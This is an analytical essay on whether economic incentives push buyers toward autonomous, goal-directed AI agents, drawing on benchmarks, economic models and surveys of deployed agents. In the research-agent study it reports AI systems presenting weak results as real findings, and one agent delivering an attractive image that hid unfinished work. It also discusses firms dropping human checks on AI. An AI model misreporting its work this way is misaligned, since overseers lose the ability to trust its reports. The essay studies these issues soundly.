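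But part of the argument holds without those assumptions. Suppose the developers improve only the two skills below 100, and stop improving each one when it reaches 100. The scores are then 100, 100, 150, 300 and 1,000, so the machine is still far better than people at some things. This requires only that one machine has all the skills and keeps its original strengths.

Real models are uneven. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. The same model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since one test may be harder than the other, and neither shows how far the model is above or below a person. Still, most people who could solve nearly all of those maths problems probably wouldn't struggle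 with office work.

Replacing a worker doesn't require a broad or superior mind. The machine can already do a job that needs only a score of 80 in its second-weakest skill, even though it is below human level in that skill. Its scores of 40 and 1,000 in other skills don't matter to this employer. If the employer uses a general model, however, the strong skills come with it. A dental practice might use a model capable of research mathematics as its receptionist because that was the cheapest way to get one that could handle phone calls.

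Replacing workers in nearly all paid jobs is different, because those jobs together require nearly every skill people have. Grace's argument would apply almost in full to a single system that did all of this work. But if many systems shared it, each might be superior only in its own field, as a calculator is.

The unevenness also supports the reading-group participant's view that checking for every human ability is the wrong test of danger. Someone worried about the strongest skill in the table would have had reason to worry long before the weakest reached 100.

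### Tests of tasks and of whole projects

If the worst-done task limits the quality of a whole job, AI systems should do much better on separate tasks than on complete pieces of work. Several recent tests allow a rough comparison of the two.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 1,320 separate tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment company, using a spreadsheet of prices. Other experts compare the AI's version with a professional's and pick the one they prefer or call it a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score as of February 2026. The experts preferred its work 60% of the time and called it a tie another 14%, according to *What do "economic value"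 benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026).

That 74% may be slightly inflated. In results for earlier models, GPT-5 did better with spreadsheets and other structured formats than with plain text. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that neat layout may have swayed the graders. More importantly, each GDPval task comes with clear instructions and all the files it needs, which is rare in office work.

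Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a test, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, that instead uses 240 complete freelance projects, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and product designs. Freelancers had already done the projects for pay on the platform Upwork. The work took them 28.9 hours on average, though half the projects took less than about 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

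When the index came out, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in less than eight months, Fable 5 raised the top rate to 15.8%, while Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Progress was rapid, but the best system still failed on more than four projects in five.

| Test | Work | Human time | Best result |
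|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Self-contained office tasks | 7 hours on average | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law tasks, with irrelevant files mixed in | 2 hours on average | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly with visual output | 29 hours on average | 15.8% (2026) |

Differences in the models tested don't fully explain the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting but 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at a medium one. The scores differ partly because freelance projects often call for 3D models or video, which these systems handle less well than text. The early tests also gave the systems only an hour per project, without some of the usual professional software.

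The length of a project explains surprisingly little about whether AI systems succeed at it. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects took humans longer, and if anything it rose slightly. It would have fallen if every hour of work added more steps that could go wrong. APEX-Agents, which Brand and Burnham also review, has the shortest tasks in the table but much lower scores than GDPval, although its designers deliberately made the tasks hard for models. So these projects seem to fit Kremer's model with one very low *q* better than a multiplication of 20 equally reliable steps. A system may finish a long design project in minutes and then fail at a short project because it can't transcribe music.

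The failures are consistent with this. In the first round, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%; some projects had both problems. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. Someone who saw only the picture might have accepted the work, but the 3D model supposedly behind the picture was crude and untextured.

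Checking the work takes much the same skills as doing it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. On average, its ratings of older models agreed with people's, but it rated GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the human figure. This limits how far machines can raise their reliability by correcting each other. The Center found that results improved when a separate critic reviewed each project and sent it back for changes, but a critic that can't use the software will miss the same faults as the worker.

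The index also supports a rough cost comparison with human workers. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and roughly one attempt in six succeeded. If every attempt used the full amount, each success would cost about $950, while the average project was worth about $630. The real cost was lower because not every attempt used its full budget, but checking the results also costs money. A client who knew which projects suited the system could spend far less per success, since early successes were concentrated in a few kinds of work, such as sound effects, logos and report writing.

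The gap between tasks and projects is weak evidence that whole jobs take a broad mind, because the systems tested were already built on broad models and still fell short on projects. In some of the tests, those models also relied on separate programs to generate images, speech and video, so the systems combined a broad model with Drexler's services. None of the tests involved redesigning the work around a narrow machine, as Strowager did. They show how well a general system can do work that people had arranged for other people.

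Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index wouldn't mean that a machine could replace a freelancer, because the index leaves out work that requires talking to clients, physical labour or waiting months to see whether something worked. Brand and Burnham expect that higher scores on all three tests would mostly lead people to spend less time doing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. This is close to what Gans and Goldfarb's model predicts when machines take over some tasks but not others.

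Research is an extreme case, because deciding what to do is a large part of the job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each system was built on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

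The systems did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The systems had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. As instructed, they got reviews from other AI tools, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds. The systems mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

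Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on AutomationBench, so the results may already be out of date.

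The systems could write the code, run the experiments and understand the question, but they had trouble judging whether the work was good enough, abandoning a failed approach and using the time they had left. A laboratory that needs a person for those decisions could give much of a researcher's work to a machine but could not replace the researcher entirely.

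## Why buyers might pay for agency, and how much of it

A laboratory whose machines write the code and run the experiments still has to pay someone to decide what to try next. If a machine could make that decision too, the laboratory would save that salary, so it has a reason to pay more for a machine with agency. This is the best reason to doubt Grace's claim. The microscope shows that a valuable machine can lack agency, but if agency sells, companies will build it, and most machines that do valuable mental work may end up having it.

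### Tools that advise and agents that act

Much of this debate goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who suggested in 2011 that very advanced AI could remain a tool. He distinguished tools from agents. Both use the data they have to calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like that route can ask for another.

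Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software. If so, anyone who can build an agent can build an equally capable tool by having the software explain its calculation instead of acting on it. He expected such a tool to be extremely useful and far safer than the agent. Like the chess program that only suggests moves to a player, it would have little autonomy but could still be goal-directed.

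In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern argues that agents will beat tool AIs because people slow the work down when they have to approve every action, and because a system that can act learns better.

### When people are the slowest part

The argument about speed relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only one part gets faster. If human review takes a fraction *h* of the total time, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, then

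overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*. When review takes half the time, even an instant machine only doubles the speed.

Suppose a program assesses insurance claims and a clerk spends ten minutes checking each one.

| Program's time per claim | Clerk's time | Total | Speed gained by dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 times |
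| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 11 times |
| 6 seconds | 10 minutes | 10 minutes 6 seconds | 101 times |

Making the program a hundred times faster only halves the total time, but it makes dropping the check far more attractive. Dropping it would then make the insurer 101 times as fast, compared with twice as fast under the slower program. As Gwern points out, a firm might even accept a program that is worse than the clerk in other ways because it is so much faster.

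The insurer could also hire more clerks to check claims at the same time. This would clear the queue, though each claim would still cost ten minutes of a clerk's wages. Or a clerk could check only one claim in twenty, which would cut the average checking time to half a minute per claim. Amdahl's law is therefore a reason to check less, but not necessarily to stop checking, and a machine's autonomy can increase gradually.

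Some markets leave little room for compromise. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell shares in a fraction of a second. A firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose to one that didn't.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", each player has the help of a chess program. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from around 2007 human errors decided more and more games, some as trivial as a misplaced click, and the players' main remaining contribution was to prepare opening moves. But chess is unusually favourable to this argument, because the program is designed to do exactly what the player wants, which is to win. In insurance, a clerk may catch a claim that the program rejected correctly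 by its own rules but that the insurer would be ashamed to reject.

Buyers may also want agents because they want results rather than advice. A driver, for example, wants directions only in order to arrive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. The post *Tools want to become agents* adds that even a tool might recommend being used as an agent. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan, the tool itself is an especially useful resource, so the best plan may be to let it act. The user could still refuse, but would then have to settle for a worse plan.

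Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, and claims only that the pressure to adopt them will remain.

### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern also argues that a system can learn much more from the same amount of data if it chooses what to learn from. This argument is more surprising, because it implies that agents would be better even at giving advice.

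Suppose a machine has to find the temperature above which a vaccine spoils, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, to within a tenth of a degree. Each test shows whether the vaccine survives at one temperature. If somebody else picks the temperatures at random, the machine needs roughly 1,000 tests before it has one close enough to the answer. If the machine picks them itself, it can test the midpoint of the remaining range each time. That halves the range with every test, so ten tests are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024. For an error of ε, as a fraction of the whole range, the number of tests is roughly

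1/ε when the tests are random, and log₂(1/ε) when the machine chooses them.

Few real problems are this simple, but the advantage can be large. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip an object. A system that only studied recordings of random arm movements would probably learn nothing, because none of them would show a successful grip. An arm that tries its best guess and adjusts can gradually improve. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves and reached professional level. It then became better than any human by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that weren't in the human games.

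This argument covers many things that few people would call agency. Gwern counts it as an action when a system decides which part of an image to examine closely, how long to spend on a question, or which examples to train on next. A machine that chooses its own vaccine tests has only as much influence over the world as the laboratory gives it. A developer could also let a system act during training and then sell it as a tool. AlphaGo learned by playing, but it could have worked as an adviser to a human player. So the advantages of acting while learning give developers a reason to use agency in training, but give buyers a weaker reason to want it in the finished product.

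Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, in which case it works just like a tool. Tools are therefore a subset of agents, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, and it does better where acting helps.

Gwern admits that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time ahead of it to make exploring worthwhile. One could also accept the proof and still believe that the best tools are as intelligent as the best agents, since it shows only that agents are no worse.

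A bigger problem for buyers is that the proof is about what the best possible agent can do, and a real agent may not do it. A program that can delete files without permission can do everything that a program that needs permission can, since it can always ask first. Most people would still pay more for the one that needs permission, because they don't trust the other to ask when it should.

Another reply is that intellectual work is mostly prediction. Large language models get much of their ability from predicting the next word in a huge, fixed collection of text, which involves no action in the world. The part that turns such a model into an agent can be fairly small. Gwern objects that much of the text records what people did to get what they wanted, so a model that predicts it also learns to imitate agents. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, could already imitate agents without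 any training in how to act.

If an agent's intelligence comes mostly from its ability to predict, tools need not be much less intelligent than agents. But this doesn't help tools compete, because a developer can then also turn a good predictor into an agent at little extra cost. Even a small demand for agents might be enough for companies to build them.

### A model of AI that works alone or only advises

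In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) try to work out how much autonomy is worth by modelling an economy in which each person has one unit of time and a level of knowledge between 0 and 1. Each piece of work contains a problem whose difficulty is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A person who knows enough to solve the problem produces one unit of output, and otherwise produces nothing. Someone with knowledge of 0.2 therefore solves 20% of problems when working alone.

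People can also form firms, in which workers bring the problems they can't solve to a more knowledgeable colleague, called a solver. Each request takes up a fraction *h* of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A solver can therefore support

*n* = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*))

workers who each have knowledge *z*. If *h* is 0.5, that means 2.5 workers with knowledge of 0.2, or 10 workers with knowledge of 0.8.

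Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, which all have the same knowledge and each need one unit of computing power. An autonomous agent can do the work itself or help a worker as a solver, while one without autonomy can only help. They assume there is enough computing power to run more agents than people can use. The surplus agents sit idle if AI can only help, but if it is autonomous they work alone, which raises total output. Ide and Talamàs report that their comparison still holds, with some qualifications, when computing power is much scarcer.

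Autonomy has an even more striking effect on the price of AI. Suppose the AI has knowledge of 0.85. With autonomy, each AI agent rents for 0.85, which is what it can produce alone and what a person with the same knowledge earns. Without autonomy, its advice is still useful, but it rents for nothing because suppliers compete and there are always idle agents. Both machines have the same knowledge, but only the autonomous one meets the standard of equal price.

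Autonomy doesn't benefit everyone in the model. If knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, *h* is 0.5, and the AI's knowledge is 0.85, the equations give the following wages, measured in solved problems.

| Person's knowledge | No AI | AI only advises | AI can also work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

The least knowledgeable of these three people does best when AI only advises. The help is free, so she solves 85% of her problems and keeps everything she produces. When AI can also work alone, its time becomes valuable, so she pays 0.34 for the help and keeps 0.51. The most knowledgeable person prefers AI that can work alone, because she can supervise about 13 AI workers and solve the problems they can't. The person whose knowledge matches the AI's loses in both cases, but she loses more when it can work alone,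 because it can then do exactly what she does.

A less capable AI, with knowledge of only 0.425, changes the result for the least knowledgeable people. Autonomy now harms them, because they compete with the AI for work and have to rely on less knowledgeable solvers. So even though autonomy raises total output in the model, many workers would prefer AI that only advises. The owners of computing power and the most knowledgeable people would gain from autonomy, and they may have more say in which AI their firms buy.

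The model leaves out some of the strongest reasons to limit autonomy. In the model, an AI agent that fails produces nothing but does no damage, and nobody has to check agents' work. Agents also don't choose their own objectives or find their own projects. The model therefore supports paying for autonomy but has little to do with goal-directedness.

### A model of economic growth with tools or agents

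Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can also replace them. Output in both depends on capital *K*, technology *A* and labour *L*:

output = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

In Tool World, *L* is the number of human workers. In Agent World, it is

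*L* = human workers + *ω* × AI agents

where *ω* is the number of average workers that one AI agent can match, somewhere from 1 to 10. Suppose there are as many AI agents as human workers, and each matches one person. Then *L* doubles and output rises by 57%, because 2^0.65 is about 1.57, even before the economy builds more capital or invents anything.

AI also helps with research, which improves technology. In Tool World, it raises each human researcher's output of ideas by 10% to 90%. In Agent World, each AI research agent can match 1 to 20 human researchers, and developers can add more agents by buying more computing power. Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations drawn from wide ranges.

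The economy grew by an average of 5.8% a year with agents and 2.0% with tools, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. The median difference was 2.6 points. In about 2% of the runs, the economy grew faster with tools, but only by around 0.1 points. This happened when AI agents were inefficient and there was too little computing power to run many of them.

By 2045, the economy with agents was 3.55 times as large on average. An economy that grew by 5.8% a year for 20 years would end up only about twice as large as one that grew by 2.0%. The average is higher because growth exploded in some of the runs.

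Sytsma calls the advantage of agents unsurprising, because in the model the size of the human population limits Tool World but not Agent World. The model also lets tools raise output only by speeding up research, so a tool that helped an accountant do twice as many accounts would add nothing directly. Its AI agents are always at least as productive as an average worker and can replace people perfectly. Agent World therefore comes close to assuming general replacement, in the sense used for economic substitutability, so the model can't be used to test whether replacing workers requires agency.

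The model also assumes that developers have solved *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Sytsma made this assumption to estimate how much people would give up by avoiding agents. For tools to be the better choice through 2045, their safety and other benefits would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025, depending on how much society dislikes risk. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the benefits would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times that output.

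Preventing a large enough catastrophe could easily be worth that much to society. But a company deciding whether to buy an agent doesn't make this calculation, since most of the safety benefits would go to other people.

### How much goal-directedness is worth buying

Even if buyers want some agency, they may not want much. Grace (2022) made this argument about goal-directedness in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She was responding to a common argument that AI could cause human extinction or a similar disaster. That argument starts from the idea that people will build goal-directed AI because it is economically valuable.

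Grace's main point is that goal-directedness varies widely, from an ordinary thermostat at one extreme to a *utility maximiser* at the other. A utility maximiser always takes the action it expects to score best on a single measure of how good the outcome is, so it would try to control almost anything that could help raise that score. As an example, Grace imagines a thermostat that keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, paying for research and eventually building a mining empire.

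Buyers might be happy with something in between. Grace describes a house-tidying machine that follows a huge number of rules, each for a particular situation. The rules could reliably produce a tidy house, but the machine wouldn't look for new ways to tidy or try to make itself more single-minded. She calls such systems *weak pseudo-agents*.

Buyers have a reason to want a more goal-directed machine, because it can take an objective and work out what to do, while a less goal-directed one needs a person to work that out and give it instructions. But if a utility maximiser causes terrible damage whenever its goal is slightly wrong, a less extreme version will probably still cause smaller problems for its owner. Grace adds that employers often prefer workers who predictably follow the rules to those who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

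Some invented numbers show how this works. The last two columns give the buyer's benefit minus the buyer's share of the damage.

| Goal-directedness | Benefit to the buyer | Total damage | Buyer bears all the damage | Buyer bears a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9.75 |
| Medium | 14 | 3 | 11 | 13.25 |
| High | 16 | 8 | 8 | 14 |

A buyer who bears all the damage chooses the medium level of agency. If three quarters of the damage falls on other people, the buyer chooses the high level, although society would still be better off with the medium one. With these numbers, the buyer switches when their share of the damage falls below 40%.

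Grace accepts that buyers would choose more agency than is best for society because some of the harm falls on others, but she sees no reason to expect a very high degree of agency. Whether she is right depends on how much of the damage buyers bear. Suppose an extreme level of goal-directedness gives the buyer a benefit of 17 and causes total damage of 40. A buyer who bore a quarter of the damage would get only 7 and would avoid that level, while one who bore 1% would get 16.6, more than any other level offers. Her argument also requires buyers to foresee the damage, so it is weaker for a machine that seems helpful for years and then does something disastrous than for one that annoys its owner every week.

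YouTube benefited from making its recommendation system more goal-directed. It once chose recommendations by predicting which video a person would watch next. Then it added a system trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, to account for how a recommendation would affect what the person watched later. According to a talk by the lead researcher, which Gwern quotes, this was YouTube's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years. The new system steered further ahead but was hardly more autonomous, since the old one also made recommendations without human approval. Any harm from people watching too much would fall mostly on the viewers, as in the last column of the table.

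Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, dispute Grace's account of what makes goal-directedness dangerous. They define goal-directedness as the ability to achieve objectives reliably, and argue that it becomes more dangerous as the objectives become more complex. On this view, a machine can be a threat without being close to a perfect maximiser. Acquiring money, for example, is a useful step towards many complex objectives.

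This is a serious problem for Grace's argument, because buyers want machines that reliably achieve complex objectives. Rules may be enough to tidy a house, but it would be very hard to list in advance everything a manager must do to keep a struggling factory open. Grace says that her rule-based machine wouldn't be reliable in new circumstances. But reliability doesn't require unlimited effort. A good factory manager keeps working on the problem when a supplier goes bankrupt, but doesn't burn down a competitor's warehouse. Buyers would pay for that persistence, but would mostly prefer a machine that doesn't commit crimes to reach its goal. Whether developers can build such a machine is a technical question that can't be answered by looking at demand alone.

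Buyers also don't need the machine to supply all the goal-directedness, as long as the person and the machine together achieve the goal. A shop owner could decide each morning what the machine should do, and the machine could plan how to get it done by evening. It would never need a plan for next year. This limits how far ahead the machine plans, but it doesn't make the machine safe, because a very capable one could do a lot of harm in a day. The arrangement becomes less attractive if the machine's judgement is much better than the owner's, because each instruction from the owner may then make the results worse.

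### When checking costs more than doing

Limits on a machine's agency work only if somebody can check what it does. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that checking will become the main constraint as AI improves. In their model, the cost of having AI do a task falls quickly as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore keeps growing.

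Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chatbots, image generators and programs that write short pieces of code caught on first, since people can judge the output in seconds. A tax strategy that an auditor may challenge in five years is much harder to judge. For work like that, a buyer can either give the machine less to do or stop checking.

Suppose a finished task is worth $100. The machine costs $1 to run, and a check that catches every mistake costs $60. Without the check, 5% of tasks contain a mistake that does $1,600 of damage, so the average damage is $80 per task.

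| | Buyer bears all the damage | Buyer bears a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| With the check | $39 | $39 |
| Without the check | $19 | $79 |

If the buyer has to pay for all the damage, checking is worth the cost. If other people bear three quarters of it, the buyer makes twice as much by skipping the check. Catalini and colleagues warn of the same problem in their model, where it is rational for each company to deploy unverified AI while the risks build up for everyone. They recommend liability rules that make companies pay for the harm they cause, which would move the buyer in this example back to the first column.

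They also expect people to get worse at checking. Junior employees learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, so a firm that automates those parts may have fewer experienced reviewers later. Using AI to check AI is cheaper, but the two systems may miss the same errors.

These predictions come from a theory, not measurements, and checking might become cheaper than Catalini and colleagues expect. Computers can already verify some mathematical proofs automatically, for example, and running a program often shows quickly whether it works. But their argument changes what Amdahl's law implies. If human review is the slowest and most expensive part of the work, buyers will be tempted to remove it even where it is still useful. A company that gives its machines a lot of autonomy may have stopped checking their work, so its decision is poor evidence that the machines can be trusted with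 it.

### Which kind of agency the argument supports

The economic argument is strongest for autonomy. Human approval takes time and money, and both matter more as machines get faster and cheaper. Under job replacement, some autonomy follows from the definition. If a clerk still has to approve every insurance claim, the machine has taken over only part of the clerk's job. But the autonomy may be narrow and need not involve much goal-directedness. For example, an automatic ticket barrier works all day without human approval, but all it does is open for valid tickets.

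The case for goal-directedness is more limited. Buyers have good reason to want a machine that keeps working towards an objective when something unexpected happens, as long as it stays within the limits they set. They have much less reason to want one that pursues the objective by any available route, except when other people bear most of the damage or nobody notices it until it is too late. These exceptions could be common, and how common they are depends on law and the cost of checking as much as on what machines can do.

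General replacement of human workers would include the people who now set objectives, supervise the work and decide when to stop, so machines would have to supply much of the goal-directedness that people supply today. That goal-directedness could come from one system or, as Drexler imagined, from many narrow ones working together. In either case, buyers could no longer get a goal-directed result by pairing a capable machine with a person who knows what to ask for.

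## How much autonomy paying users give AI systems

If autonomy is worth paying for, firms that use AI at work should already be giving their systems a lot of it. But most of the firms researchers have studied give their systems little autonomy. The systems take a few steps and then wait for a person.

### Agents in ordinary firms

The broadest evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 20 teams that build AI agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. The paper focuses on the 86 survey responses about systems already deployed to real users, either fully or as a pilot. It counts a system as an agent if it combines a language model with tools and can carry out a task in several steps. Some of these agents only recommend an action and leave a person to take it.

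Sixty respondents reported how many steps their system takes before a person intervenes. The number was at most about ten for 68% of the systems, and fewer than five for 47%. One of the 20 teams interviewed helps doctors get insurers to approve treatments. Its agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent does each part on its own, but the builders fixed the order and the objective. Sixteen of the 20 teams used a fixed workflow like this. Only one let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the real system) with strict automatic checks.

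Firms still find these systems valuable. Of the builders who answered, 80% wanted higher productivity and 72% wanted to save hours of human work. Of those who had compared their agent with ordinary software or with people, 83% preferred the agent. The interviewed teams described running costs as negligible next to the pay of the doctors and senior engineers whose time the agents saved. These results show that a system can save expensive labour with very little autonomy. They don't establish that buyers would pay as much for it as for a human worker, because Pan and colleagues did not ask what buyers would pay.

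The builders restrict autonomy mainly because the systems aren't reliable enough. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top development priority for 38% of them, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. They can't yet prevent mistakes, so they limit the harm a mistake can do. For example, one agent that investigates software failures can read the company's systems and write a report but can't change anything.

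These firms were under less pressure to be fast than Amdahl's law might suggest. Two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewed teams said that such agents were still about ten times as fast as people. Only five of the 20 teams needed an immediate response. When a result isn't urgent, a firm loses little by having a person check it first.

The percentages are rough because the sample was small and not random. With 60 answers, even a random sample would leave a margin of error of about 12 points either way on the 68%. Pan and colleagues found respondents through their professional networks and through events for people who build agents, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They offer the results as evidence of how builders think, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study left out AI products that aren't agents,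 such as grammar checkers, so it probably overstates the autonomy of the AI that firms pay for. But the answers are about a year old, and firms may have relaxed their limits as models improved.

### Twelve companies that develop software

Software companies might give agents more freedom, since computers can test code automatically. For *Agentic AI in Industry* (May 2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 people at 12 companies about how they use AI to develop software. They placed each company on a six-level scale by the most advanced practice in its regular work, excluding experiments.

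| Level | What the company uses | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI tools that employees use on their own initiative | 0 |
| 1 | Assistants that the company provides | 7 |
| 2 | Agents that handle specific, limited tasks | 4 |
| 3 | Several agents that share out work under human direction | 1 |
| 4 | Agents that build complete software from a general request | 0 |
| 5 | Agents that monitor, repair and rebuild software by themselves | 0 |

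Four of the companies had tried something more advanced than they were willing to rely on. One, in an industry with strict safety rules, had agents that analyzed possible malfunctions, rated how severe each would be and drew up a table of requirements. The company kept this as an experiment because tools for safety work must have documented limits, and nobody could document the limits of a system that behaves unpredictably. Another company put its code-review agents into regular use and reportedly cut the time to fix a bug from days or weeks to hours. All the companies at level 2 still had a person verify the agents' work, and one required two people for code review.

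Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues trace the caution to two problems. First, agents often lack information because it is scattered across departments, too confidential to send to an outside model, or written in a programming language that only one company uses. Second, automatic tests can find faults in a program but don't establish that it does what the company wanted, so someone has to read the code. Two participants said that for some difficult tasks it was "faster to write code from scratch" than to check and repair the AI's version.

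Twelve companies are too few to say what is typical. Several large ones had only one participant, who may not have known what other departments were doing. The participants came through professional networks and knew more about AI than most, so the absence of anything above level 3 is more striking.

### Records of what users do

Interviews depend on what people notice and are willing to say. Usage records avoid that problem, but most published ones come from Anthropic, which makes and sells the Claude models.

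Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the length that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling slightly.

Experienced users were more likely to let the agent work on its own and step in when something went wrong. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for newer users. Some of this difference may arise because people who don't trust the agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

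Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of cases, and only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seemed irreversible. Claude made these judgements without seeing the rest of each company's system, so it could have missed a person who reviewed the work later. The sample also gives extra weight to agents that take many actions, which may make agents look more independent than they usually are.

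A high rate of automation can involve very little autonomy. In September 2025, Anthropic reported in its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, that 77% of business uses through its programming interface followed "automation" patterns, compared with about 50% in its chat product. Automation here means that the user hands over a task with little or no further input. A request to translate one document counts, even if it takes ten seconds and someone reads the result straight afterwards.

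In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) rated autonomy from 1 to 5 according to how much of the decision-making users left to Claude. Translations and calculations scored low because there is little to decide, while websites, games and presentations scored high. Autonomy in this sense differs from how much a system does between human decisions, since a program could translate a thousand documents overnight while making few choices.

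The product people used affected how much they delegated. To get a blog post, a typical user of the chat product or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while a typical Claude Code user wrote a single prompt. Claude Code usually ran on more capable models, but a smaller gap in autonomy remained when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model.

The researchers estimated each task's value from the wage of the occupation that normally does it. In the chat product and Cowork, Claude wrote 34% more per turn on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations than on tasks from the worst-paid third. But users also took 53% more turns on the better-paid tasks, so they were more involved in the valuable work.

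The published figures don't directly compare the value of a task with the autonomy users gave Claude on it. Claude used more tokens on tasks from better-paid occupations and on the kinds of output where it had more autonomy, but these could both be true even if users gave it no more autonomy on more valuable work.

### Agents that work for hours

AI companies give agents far more autonomy in their own research. Anthropic's "R&D Automation Index", published in September 2026, uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work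 was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Claude produced these ratings too. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how employees and AI had done the work in each category, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI judge work by AI, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

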